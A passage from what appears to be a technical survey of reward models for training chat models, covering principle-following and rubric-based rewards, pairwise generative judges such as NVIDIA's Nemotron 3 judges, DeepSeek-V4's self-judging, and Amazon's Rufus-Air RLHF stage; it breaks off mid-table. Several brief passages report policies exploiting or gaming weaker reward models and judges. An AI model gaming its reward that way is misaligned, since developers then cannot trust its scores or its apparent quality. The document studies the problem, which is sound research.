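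| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry, same prompts and answers | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Scalar, with principles | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| The same, "accuracy of information" for every item | 81.9 | 70.9 | |
| Generative, with principles (the released model) | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 |

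In September 2025, 81.4% was the highest score on the JudgeBench leaderboard, and 86.2% was the highest for a generative reward model on RM-Bench.

These scores depend partly on the principles, which the researchers chose separately for each category of each benchmark. In RM-Bench's safety category, they used "safety compliance" for requests a model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" for requests it should answer, so the choice of principle already indicates which kind of answer is right. For JudgeBench's logical reasoning problems they used "ethical compliance", which is an odd choice. When the scalar version judged everything by accuracy of information, its JudgeBench score fell to 70.9, only two points above the Bradley-Terry model. Most of its advantage over that model on JudgeBench therefore came from matching principles to categories, but on RM-Bench it kept most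 of its advantage with the single principle.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test whether a model follows the principle it is given. It has 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other did not. But the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5% without seeing the principles, presumably because an answer that is clearer or more accurate is usually better overall. The released generative model scored lower than every scalar model tested. The researchers suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness, because their earlier training rewarded little else. A harder test would use unfamiliar principles, or pairs in which the answer that satisfies the principle is worse overall. Without such a test, it is unclear how well the model applies new criteria.

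### Training a policy with one principle per prompt

Wang, Zeng and colleagues then used the generative model to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Each prompt had a principle attached. Qwen3-32B wrote four answers to the prompt without seeing the principle, and the generative model scored the answers on that principle.

| Model | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44.0 | 67.6 | 9.38 |
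| Trained with the Bradley-Terry model | 47.5 | 67.4 | 9.45 |
| Trained with RLBFF | 55.6 | 70.3 | 9.50 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50.0 | 71.6 | 9.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4 | 64.2 | 9.49 |

The policy performed nearly as well as or better than much more expensive models. NVIDIA puts its running cost at under 5% of theirs, but that is the cost of running Qwen3-32B, and training didn't change it.

The gain over the Bradley-Terry model may have come partly from differences other than the use of principles. The RLBFF judge also reasoned before scoring, and it started from the same model as the policy, while the Bradley-Terry model started from Llama. Malik and colleagues had found that a mismatch between the reward model's starting model and the policy's can cancel the benefit of an accurate reward model. Training the RLBFF judge also took far more computation, at 512 hours on a node of eight H100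 GPUs compared with 30 hours for the Bradley-Terry model.

NVIDIA released the weights under its Open Model License, and the training feedback is public. According to the model card, a user enters the conversation and then the principle in a separate field, and the accompanying code computes the reward from the probabilities of the two verdicts. The model runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but NVIDIA trained it only on conversations of up to 8,000 tokens.

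### The arithmetic of a rubric

RLBFF applies one principle to each answer, but a rubric combines several criteria, so it needs a rule for adding them up. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous.

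Let $s_i$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight, which is negative for mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula as

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right),$$

where the clipping turns negative results into 0. A simplified rubric for the bicarbonate question might give 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 3 for showing the calculation and −4 for advising the full 780 at once. An answer with the right dose but no calculation then earns 5/8, or 0.63.

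*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that gives credit for avoiding a mistake and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 12. The same answer scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75.

| Answer | Points | Usual formula | Credit for avoiding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, with calculation | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right dose, no calculation | 5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
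| Off-topic | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Calculation, then the full dose at once | −1 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The two formulas are nearly equivalent for GRPO, even though the variant looks more lenient. Apart from the clipping, one is a linear function of the other, and GRPO's rescaling removes such differences. The clipping, however, gives the dangerous answer and the off-topic one the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn that the dangerous answer is worse.

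### Separate checks or one overall verdict

A judge can check each criterion separately, with a program computing the weighted sum, or it can read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The single rating worked best. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on 1-to-10 ratings given without a rubric. The researchers found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

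An overall rating also needs one call to the judge instead of seven or eight. But it doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other, while separate checks tell a developer which ones an answer failed.

Checking each criterion separately can also distort the weights if the judge gives graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may score good answers higher than bad ones on every criterion, but by different amounts. If good and bad answers score 0.9 and 0.1 on accuracy but 0.6 and 0.4 on tone, accuracy has four times the influence of tone, even with equal weights.

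### Criteria from experts and criteria from models

Physicians' rubrics are expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a model could write them. They trained the same policy with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluated it on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
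| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

A model with a good reference answer wrote rubrics as useful as the physicians', but without one its rubrics were worse. This suggests that a rubric's usefulness depends on the medical knowledge behind it rather than on who writes it. *RubricBench* (2026) also found that judges choose better answers with human-written rubrics than with their own, and that more computation at inference time doesn't close the gap. This may be because the model doesn't know which criteria matter, and sampling it again adds no knowledge.

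*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derived rubrics from preference pairs. Given a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, a language model wrote criteria that explained the difference. It separated hard rules, which the prompt states explicitly, from principles, which describe good answers more generally. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric, and the researchers kept only rubrics that led it to pick the chosen answer. They used these rubrics to train Rubric-RM, a pair of models in which one writes a rubric from the prompt alone and the other applies it to two answers. For the science and medical prompts, existing reward models, including a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, had picked the preferred answers, so those rubrics explain a scalar model's preferences rather than a person's.

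One test prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges preferred a longer answer that broke the limit, while Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule and chose correctly. Its 8B version averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks weighted towards instruction following, against 57.7 for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics. Rubric-RM was also used to choose pairs for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The resulting policy scored 3.5 points higher on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, than one trained with a scalar Skywork model, but only 0.7 points higher on general chat. Liu, Xu and colleagues released the models and the dataset.

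### Rubrics that mislead the judge

Retests in 2026 were less favourable to generated rubrics. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without them on five categories of RewardBench 2. Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% on its own and 50.6% after writing a rubric first. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%. Rubric-RM scored below Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, despite being trained for the task.

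| RewardBench 2 category | Qwen3-8B, no rubric | Rubric-RM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| Focus | 74.4 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| Factuality | 52.2 | 43.9 |
| Safety | 69.6 | 37.2 |
| Average | 57.0 | 54.4 |

The average combines Rubric-RM's improvements on instruction following and focus with much worse results on safety and factuality. Instruction following and focus were the only two RewardBench 2 categories that Liu, Xu and colleagues had reported. A list of requirements drawn from a harmful request may well favour the answer that fulfils that request.

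Yue, Wu and colleagues sorted a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures by cause. The rubric was missing a criterion in 34% of them and was misaligned or too rigid in 24%. They blame writing rubrics from the prompt alone, without seeing what distinguishes the answers. For each domain, they instead have a model develop 100 labelled cases into a reusable guide with a procedure and conditional advice. The guides raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.5%, but the labelled cases came from the benchmark itself, so some of the gain may reflect learning its preferences.

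Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where rubrics should come from. They argue that criteria derived from particular answers are biased towards those answers, so their system writes rubrics from the instruction alone, then uses tools to judge each answer separately. It chose the better answer more often than rubric judges that compare pairs. Differences in tools and training may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and Wang also found that reinforcement learning made their rubric writer's criteria better at predicting preferences but less faithful as rubrics, and that higher preference accuracy did not necessarily produce better policies.

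*C2* (2026) separates the quality of a rubric from the judge's ability to use it. A Qwen3 judge scored 61.0% with no rubric and 62.4% with one chosen at random from several the model had written. It scored 74.7% with rubrics rated good and 49.3% with rubrics rated poor. Generated rubrics seem to have little effect on average because the good and bad ones cancel out.

Better drafting can remove some bad criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a method from Meta that splits broad criteria into narrower ones until they distinguish between answers. The method then drops redundant criteria and any that favour the worse answer, and gives less weight to criteria that largely measure the same thing.

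### More reliable scoring

A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it correctly. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B judge on examples from a 32B model, keeping only those that agreed with the preference labels in OpenRubrics. Its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 93.2%. They also had the policy write a rubric before each answer and rewarded it for meeting both its own criteria and the dataset's. Across three instruction-following tests, this policy scored an average of 3.9 points higher than one that used the dataset's rubrics only as a reward.

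Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, leave as little as possible for the judge to decide. Their system, from Huawei, trains models that answer questions about images. If a criterion requires a particular time, for example, a language model only extracts the time from the answer, without being given the correct value, and a program compares the two. A judge handles criteria that need interpretation, such as whether an explanation means the same as a differently worded reference. The judge isn't given the image, so it can't work out the solution itself and credit the answer with something the answer never stated.

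The Huawei system also stops easy criteria from making up for a failure on an essential one. In the bicarbonate example, an answer that shows the calculation but recommends no dose would earn 3/8 under the usual formula. If the dose is essential, the system gives that answer zero. Policies trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more on 15 benchmarks than policies trained only with verifiable rewards. In a held-out test, the trained judge matched the labels on 95.0% of criteria, but the labels came from stronger models, so the figure mainly measures agreement with those models.

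*MatrixReward*, by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), compares answers with each other instead of scoring them one at a time. For each criterion, the judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and an answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the current answers well and doesn't duplicate another criterion. The method combines these weights with the ones set in advance, then rewards answers that are close to the best result on every criterion and far from the worst.

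Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 63.0 on four writing and chat benchmarks, compared with 56.1 for the best method that scored answers separately. Applying the same weighting to separate scores reached 57.9, so most of the gain came from the comparisons. The comparisons take more computation, because with eight answers and four criteria the judge makes 112 of them per prompt instead of 32 separate checks. Asking about all the criteria at once reduced this to 28 longer comparisons and gave an average of 62.2. However, the same model was the judge in both training and the final tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

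### Who chooses, and what happens when principles conflict

In RLBFF, the principles came from what annotators happened to mention, though they had not been asked to choose principles. The agreement filter then favoured common concerns. If only one of three annotators noticed a subtle factual error, the filter removed that observation from the training data. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, OpenAI's models wrote the criteria and labelled their importance, and the researchers turned the labels into numbers, with 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. The people who will use the resulting policy had no direct part in choosing the principles, the criteria or their importance.

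Principles such as brevity and completeness often conflict, and methods resolve the conflict differently. In a weighted sum, each principle has a set weight, so enough minor strengths can outweigh a major fault. Huawei's system gives essential criteria strict priority. An overall rating leaves the trade-off to the judge, while *MatrixReward* bases it partly on how the current answers differ. RLBFF judges each prompt on a single principle, so the balance depends on how often each principle occurs in the data. None of these rules is neutral, but a developer can read and change a written weight or priority more easily than a judge's unstated preference.

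The argument for general helpfulness as the default is that no list of criteria is complete. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, argue that scoring criteria separately can miss how the parts of an answer work together, such as whether it is coherent and makes sensible trade-offs. Generated rubrics often omit criteria, which supports their view. So does the Bradley-Terry model's score of 89.5% on PrincipleBench, where a general measure of quality was enough to identify the clearer or more accurate answer in most pairs.

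The case for explicit criteria is that "better" means different things in different places. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that the top comment in some online forums is the funniest one, while on a mathematics site it is usually the most correct. Skywork's team had already run into this problem when it mixed pairs with opposite preferences. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose drawing criteria from each instruction instead of using fixed ones such as helpfulness and harmfulness. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a generic list, with items such as "response is concise", used for every prompt.

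Weng, Hu and colleagues compute a reward by averaging a rubric score, an overall rating and, where a prompt sets exact limits such as a word count, the result of a program that checks them. This raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on RM-Bench from 87.5% to 91.1%, above NVIDIA's principle model at 86.2% but below the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 at 92.8%. On RewardBench 2, its score rose from 80.0% to 85.1%, with one of the largest gains in precise instruction following. When they train a policy, they gradually reduce the weight of the overall rating, so the explicit criteria count for more towards the end.

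## December 2025 to June 2026: Laboratories train chat models with large generative judges

Through most of 2025, researchers tested generative judges by training small policies with them. From December 2025, NVIDIA used generative judges to train its Nemotron 3 chat models. It built a new judge for each of the three models, Nano, Super and Ultra, and published the judges' weights. In 2026, DeepSeek used no separate judge for DeepSeek-V4, whose policy scores its own answers.

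### Three judges for three chat models

| | Judge for Nano | Judge for Super | Judge for Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 15 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
| Starting model | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | An early Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Parameters of the judge | 235 billion | 235 billion | 550 billion |
| Parameters of the policy | 30 billion | 120 billion | 550 billion |
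| Longest input (tokens) | 128,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 |

All three judges are pairwise and use the same format. Each takes a conversation that ends with a request, followed by two candidate answers. The judge reasons in writing, then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6, which has no value for a tie. A ranking of 1 means the first answer is much better, 3 that it is slightly better, 4 that the second is slightly better, and 6 that the second is much better.

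The Ultra judge also accepts principles in a separate field. In an example on its model card (NVIDIA, 2026), a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One answer says that the model has no real-time data, and the other describes the city's usual temperatures. The principle is that a response should admit to having no real-time data, which favours the first answer. Without a principle, the judge evaluates responses on general helpfulness.

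*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model's technical report, states that the Super judge can follow principles too. NVIDIA trained the judge in the style of RLBFF so that it could steer Super's behaviour on safety and on questions about Super's identity. But the judge's model card (NVIDIA, 2026) documents only the conversation and the two answers as inputs, so anyone who downloads the judge has to guess how to enter a principle.

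NVIDIA permits commercial use of all three judges, but few people have the hardware to run them. The Ultra judge needs at least eight H200 GPUs, eight of the newer Blackwell GPUs, or sixteen H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, only a little more than the 1.1 terabytes that the judge's weights take up. NVIDIA gives no minimum for the 235B judges, but its example splits one across eight GPUs.

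Of the three cards, only the one for the Nano judge lists benchmark results. NVIDIA (2025) reports 87.3% on RM-Bench and 87.4% on JudgeBench. NVIDIA's 32B principle model had scored 86.2% and 81.4%, so the Nano judge, which is seven times as large, did much better on JudgeBench but only slightly better on RM-Bench. The scalar 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 still leads on RM-Bench with 92.8%, though it trails on JudgeBench with 80.0%. The Nano judge's weakest RM-Bench category is chat, at 76.5%, compared with 96.9% on mathematics, although NVIDIA built it mainly to judge chat because programs can check most mathematics answers.

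### A reward for accurate scores

NVIDIA trained the Nano judge with GRPO on human preference data. The judge writes eight judgments of each pair, and a program compares the three numbers in each judgment with the labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the reward as

$$R = -10\, I_{\text{format}} - |P_1 - G_1| - |P_2 - G_2| - |P_r - G_r|.$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the judge's helpfulness scores, $P_r$ is its ranking, and the $G$ values are the labels. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the judgment breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0 for a perfect judgment and negative for any other.

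If the labels are 4 and 2 for the two answers and 2 for the ranking, a judgment of 5, 2 and 1 exaggerates the first answer's lead and scores −2. A judgment of 3, 3 and 4 picks the wrong answer and scores −4. Guessing is less likely to succeed than with RM-R1, which rewards the choice alone, because the judge has to get three numbers right. But NVIDIA's formula has no extra penalty for choosing the wrong answer. If the correct ranking is 3, rankings of 2 and 4 each lose one point, although only 4 reverses the preference.

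NVIDIA trained the judge on data from HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena votes between models whose terms allow commercial use, and synthetic safety examples. It included every pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test rose steadily during training. NVIDIA added newer human preference data for the Super judge. The Super report gives no new formula. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same method, with rewards for predicting the two scores and the ranking.

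### NVIDIA's ring of comparisons

These judges compare answers two at a time, so NVIDIA has to convert their verdicts into a reward for each answer. Each training step has 128 prompts with 16 answers each, so comparing all 120 pairs per prompt would take 15,360 long judgments.

NVIDIA instead arranges the answers in a ring. The judge compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first. This takes 16 judgments per prompt, or 2,048 per step. Each answer appears in two comparisons, once in the first position and once in the second, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

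If the judge gives both answers in a pair the same score $s$, the ranking $s_r$ breaks the tie. The first answer gets $s + (3.5 - s_r)$ and the second gets $s + (s_r - 3.5)$. The table shows a ring of four answers, in which C and D tie at 3 points each and their pair has a ranking of 4.

| Comparison | Score of the first | Score of the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 3 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |
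| C and D | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| D and A | 3 | 5 |

The rewards are 4.5 for A, 3.5 for B, 2.25 for C and 3.25 for D. Because the ranking scale has no midpoint, even two equally good answers end up at least one point apart.

The ring works only if a score of 4 means about the same in every comparison, because some answers, such as B and D, are never compared directly. If the judge scores an answer more generously beside a weak neighbour, part of the reward depends on the answer's position in the ring. Win counts would be even less reliable, since each answer is compared with only two others. NVIDIA doesn't report how much accuracy the ring loses compared with judging all 120 pairs.

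When NVIDIA trained Nano with these rewards alone, its responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning that Nano writes before its answer. The judge doesn't receive that reasoning, so NVIDIA does not count this as reward hacking. Nano had apparently learned to reason longer because doing so improved its answers, but most chat prompts don't need much reasoning.

The solution was to compare lengths within each group. The response with the shortest reasoning gains up to half a point over the one with the longest. For example, if four responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning, their rewards change by +0.25, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.25. A second adjustment of the same size applies to the length of the answers. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each get another half point if their original reward is in the top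 fifth of the group. Responses became 30% shorter during training, and NVIDIA saw no loss of accuracy.

Nano scored 67.7 on Arena Hard v2, ahead of Qwen3-30B-Thinking at 57.8 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 48.6. Super scored 73.9, behind Qwen3.5-122B at 75.2 and gpt-oss-120b at 90.3. Models trained with large generative judges can therefore be competitive, but these comparisons don't isolate the judges' contribution because the models also differ in pretraining, data and size.

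### Win counts and fixed anchors

In *RRC* (August 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of turning pairwise verdicts into rewards. They trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples, starting from the same Llama models. The generative models ranked answers much better, but this advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers used them for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

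In that method, the judge compares each sampled answer with a reference answer from the current policy, and the reward is the probability of the word that names the sampled answer as the winner. A long chain of reasoning has usually settled the verdict before that word, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. An answer that narrowly beats the reference then gets about the same reward as one that beats it easily. The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which differs from the answer's quality.

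Wang, Zhu and colleagues use only the judge's verdicts. In one version, each answer's reward is proportional to the number of other answers in its group that it beats. In another, a frozen reference policy writes a fixed set of answers to the same prompt, called anchors, and the reward is proportional to the number of anchors beaten.

| Method | Judgments for 16 answers | Judgments for 100 answers |
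|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | 4,950 |
| Four anchors | 64 | 400 |
| NVIDIA's ring | 16 | 100 |
| Pointwise judge, one score each | 16 | 100 |

The last row shows why Song and colleagues trained a pointwise judge. How many judgments anchors save depends on the number of anchors. With eight anchors, 16 answers need 128 judgments, more than comparing every pair. According to the paper, the number of judgments without anchors is proportional to $m \log m$ for $m$ answers. A sorting algorithm would need about that many comparisons, 64 for 16 answers, but it requires consistent verdicts.

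A judge's verdicts may be inconsistent, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. The researchers can collect eight verdicts on each pair and give more weight to the clearer majorities. If A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3, the method keeps the two larger majorities and discards the third, so the final order is A, B, C.

The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy with each kind of reward. The table gives the results with 8B reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers.

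| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 |

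The method mattered about as much as the size of the judge. A 3B judge with win counts raised the policy to 36.4 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above the 35.8 from an 8B judge with verdict probabilities. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, the policies trained with scalar scores or probabilities scored lower than before training, while those trained on wins stayed about the same or improved.

Taking eight votes helped less than changing the method and took eight times as much compute. When the policy answered without reasoning first, voting slightly lowered two of the scores. Using eight or sixteen anchors gave a substantial gain, but with 256 the results levelled off or declined. The researchers suspect that so many answers from one policy are too similar to add information.

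Fixed anchors also stop working once a policy improves enough to beat all of them with every answer, because all the rewards in a group are then equal and GRPO gets no training signal. Harder anchors would delay this, and comparisons within the group avoid it because the opponents improve along with the policy. The study did not include NVIDIA's ring, so it is unclear whether 16 judgments with graded scores train a policy as well as 64 that only name a winner.

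### A judge as large as the policy

The judge used to train Nano had about eight times as many parameters as Nano, and the one used to train Super had about twice as many as Super. The same 235B judge would have been less than half the size of Ultra. NVIDIA writes that larger, more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. Reasoning judges reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases" remained, so NVIDIA built a judge from Ultra itself and trained it on more data.

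NVIDIA reports what its developers observed but gives no measurements. It doesn't show results from training Ultra with the older judge, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement came from size, the added data or the new starting model.

A judge's starting model may matter, since reward models that shared the policy's lineage trained it better in the RewardBench 2 experiments. The judges for Nano and Super started from Qwen, a different model family. The Ultra judge started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Ultra, as did Ultra's own reinforcement learning. NVIDIA doesn't mention lineage as a reason for the change, but the change fits that finding.

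NVIDIA used the judge to train a chat specialist in several rounds. After each round, the developers tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and collected prompts that targeted its weaknesses. They could also give the judge new principles. For example, if the policy invented current weather reports after one round, they could attach the principle about real-time data to the relevant prompts in the next, and the judge would mark down the invented reports without any change to its weights.

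Given several principles, the judge produces two scores and a ranking for each one, then two overall scores and an overall ranking. Only the overall scores become rewards, so the judge weighs the principles against one another, as it would when giving a single rating against a whole rubric. Developers can still use the separate scores to see which principle an answer failed.

The chat specialist is one of more than ten that NVIDIA trained for different fields. In the last stage, the specialists teach the main model token by token, much as Su and colleagues trained their judge. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* training guide shows that the judge used to train the chat specialist also scored the main model's answers in an earlier stage, when that model learned from many kinds of tasks at once.

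### DeepSeek-V4: The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek had already built its judges from its own chat models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the reward model for V3 from a fine-tuned version of V3, using preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. The company hoped the reasoning would reduce reward hacking.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases still grade the answers that a program can check. For everything else, DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models. It collects prompts with rubrics, and the policy writes answers and then judges them. Reinforcement learning trains the same network for both tasks, so the judge changes along with the policy.

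DeepSeek gives two main reasons for this arrangement. The judge can use all of the policy's reasoning ability, which DeepSeek says makes the scores highly robust. The judge also needs only a small, varied set of human annotations because it can generalise from them, whereas a scalar reward model needs a large collection of preferences.

Using the policy as its own judge may also save hardware, though DeepSeek doesn't mention this. In NVIDIA's guide, the stage that trains the chat specialist uses 80 nodes, 20 of them for the judge and the software around it. A policy that judges itself still has to generate all the judgments, but it doesn't need a second set of weights.

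DeepSeek describes the judge only briefly and reports no experiments on it. It doesn't compare the self-judging policy with one trained by a separate judge, say how many annotations it used, or specify the reward used to train the judging. V4's strong performance shows that the method is compatible with good results, but its benchmark scores are little evidence about the judge because V4 also has a new architecture, new pretraining data and a new final training stage.

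### Whether a model favours its own answers

A judge may rate its own writing above equally good writing by others, a bias called self-preference. The simplest form of this bias, an equal bonus for every answer, does no harm in GRPO because all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so the bonus cancels out of the advantages. The bias would matter if the judge compared the policy's answers with another model's, or if a developer used the judge to choose between two chat models.

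Mistakes that the policy and the judge share are more serious. Suppose a policy has learned the wrong date for a treaty, and 12 of its 16 answers give that date. When the policy judges its own answers, it relies on the same wrong date, so it scores those 12 answers 1 and the four correct ones 0. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each correct one −1.73. Training then makes the correct date even rarer. Sampling more judgments wouldn't help if most of them repeated the mistake.

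A rubric that states the correct date would prevent this, which may be why DeepSeek pairs its judge with rubrics. But a rubric protects only against errors its author anticipated. Human annotations can correct the judge more generally, though DeepSeek presents needing so few of them as an advantage.

The Ultra judge is separate from the policy, but it shares Ultra's pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so it probably makes many of the same factual errors. Unlike DeepSeek's judge, it was trained on a large set of preference data, and its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. A judge from another model family would make mistakes that are more independent of the policy's, but the RewardBench 2 experiments suggest that it might also train the policy less well. Nobody has yet shown which of these effects is larger for models of this size.

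A direct test would train the same policy three times, once with itself as the judge, once with a frozen copy of itself, and once with an equally accurate judge from another model family. People or programs would then check the answers, especially to questions the policy initially got wrong. Neither DeepSeek nor NVIDIA includes such a comparison in its account of its judge.

### Other laboratories' reward systems

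*GLM-5* (2026), a February report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a system for general chat that combines rules, trained models that score finished answers, and generative judges. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can test. Generative judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more from one run to the next. Z.ai also uses answers written by people to guide the model's style.

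*AgentOmnia* (2026), from July, combines rules and rubrics to train models that carry out tasks. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the attempt instead. The developers turn every result into 0 or 1, which is simpler than NVIDIA's graded scores but can't separate two successful attempts. They say generative judging is a main bottleneck in training speed. They also test how well candidate judges rank attempts within a group, since a judge that reverses two attempts would reward the worse one.

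### The judge behind the published weights

Self-judging changes what outsiders get from a release. DeepSeek published V4's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can prompt the model to judge answers, but it is not the judge that DeepSeek used in training. DeepSeek used self-judging while training more than ten specialists, and the judge changed with every update. DeepSeek then trained the final model to imitate the specialists' probabilities. The final model may have inherited their skill at judging, but DeepSeek's report doesn't say whether this stage included any judging tasks.

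In the rubric tests by Yue, Wu and colleagues, the published weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, scored about 68% on five of RewardBench 2's six categories. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1% on all six. A strong chat model is evidently not always a strong judge when given an ordinary prompt, though the larger V4-Pro may do better, and V4 may need rubrics like those from its training to judge well.

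NVIDIA's release lets others repeat much more of the process. It includes the judge, the prompts for each stage and the code, and the training guide uses the published judge by default. Repeating the chat specialist's training still requires 80 nodes with four GPUs each and a copy of the main model from partway through training. NVIDIA has published an earlier version of the judge's preference data and plans to release the updated version, which others would need to retrain the judge.

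A separate judge also helps developers whose own policy is too weak to judge well. With NVIDIA's *rl/nemo_rl/rlhf* guide, they can choose any compatible judge for their policy. A separate judge can also select data generated by other models. For Ultra's supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA sampled several GLM-5 answers to each chat prompt and used one of its own GenRMs to pick the best.

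## 2025 and 2026: What other researchers did with the released models

Amazon trained its language model Rufus-Air with a reward model that another company had published. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes all eight training stages, which started from the public base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base (106 billion parameters). The team began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work. In the last stage, which the team calls RLHF, the reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The team collected no new human preferences.

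### Amazon's final training stage

The last stage was meant to fix two problems: the model's answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming much more useful, and none of those stages had checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. Chang and colleagues chose an open reward model over an in-house one so that other teams could repeat the stage. That doesn't explain why they used Skywork's Qwen version instead of its Llama version of the same size, which is also public and averaged 6.5 points higher on Skywork's benchmarks. The Qwen version has the more permissive licence, but they don't give this as a reason.

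The stage runs last because its reward is the easiest to game. Stages scored with known answers or program tests come first, so the policy trains for less time against a learned score. The instruction-following stage also relies on a language-model judge, but it runs early because the policy could already nearly do the task, which left little room for gaming. The order doesn't protect what the policy learned earlier, since every stage updates the same parameters. The team says this order worked but doesn't claim to have shown that it is the best.

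Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. They removed examples with missing, empty or degenerate answers and scored the rest with the Skywork model.

| Dataset | Pairs kept | Score, chosen | Score, rejected | Tokens, chosen | Tokens, rejected |
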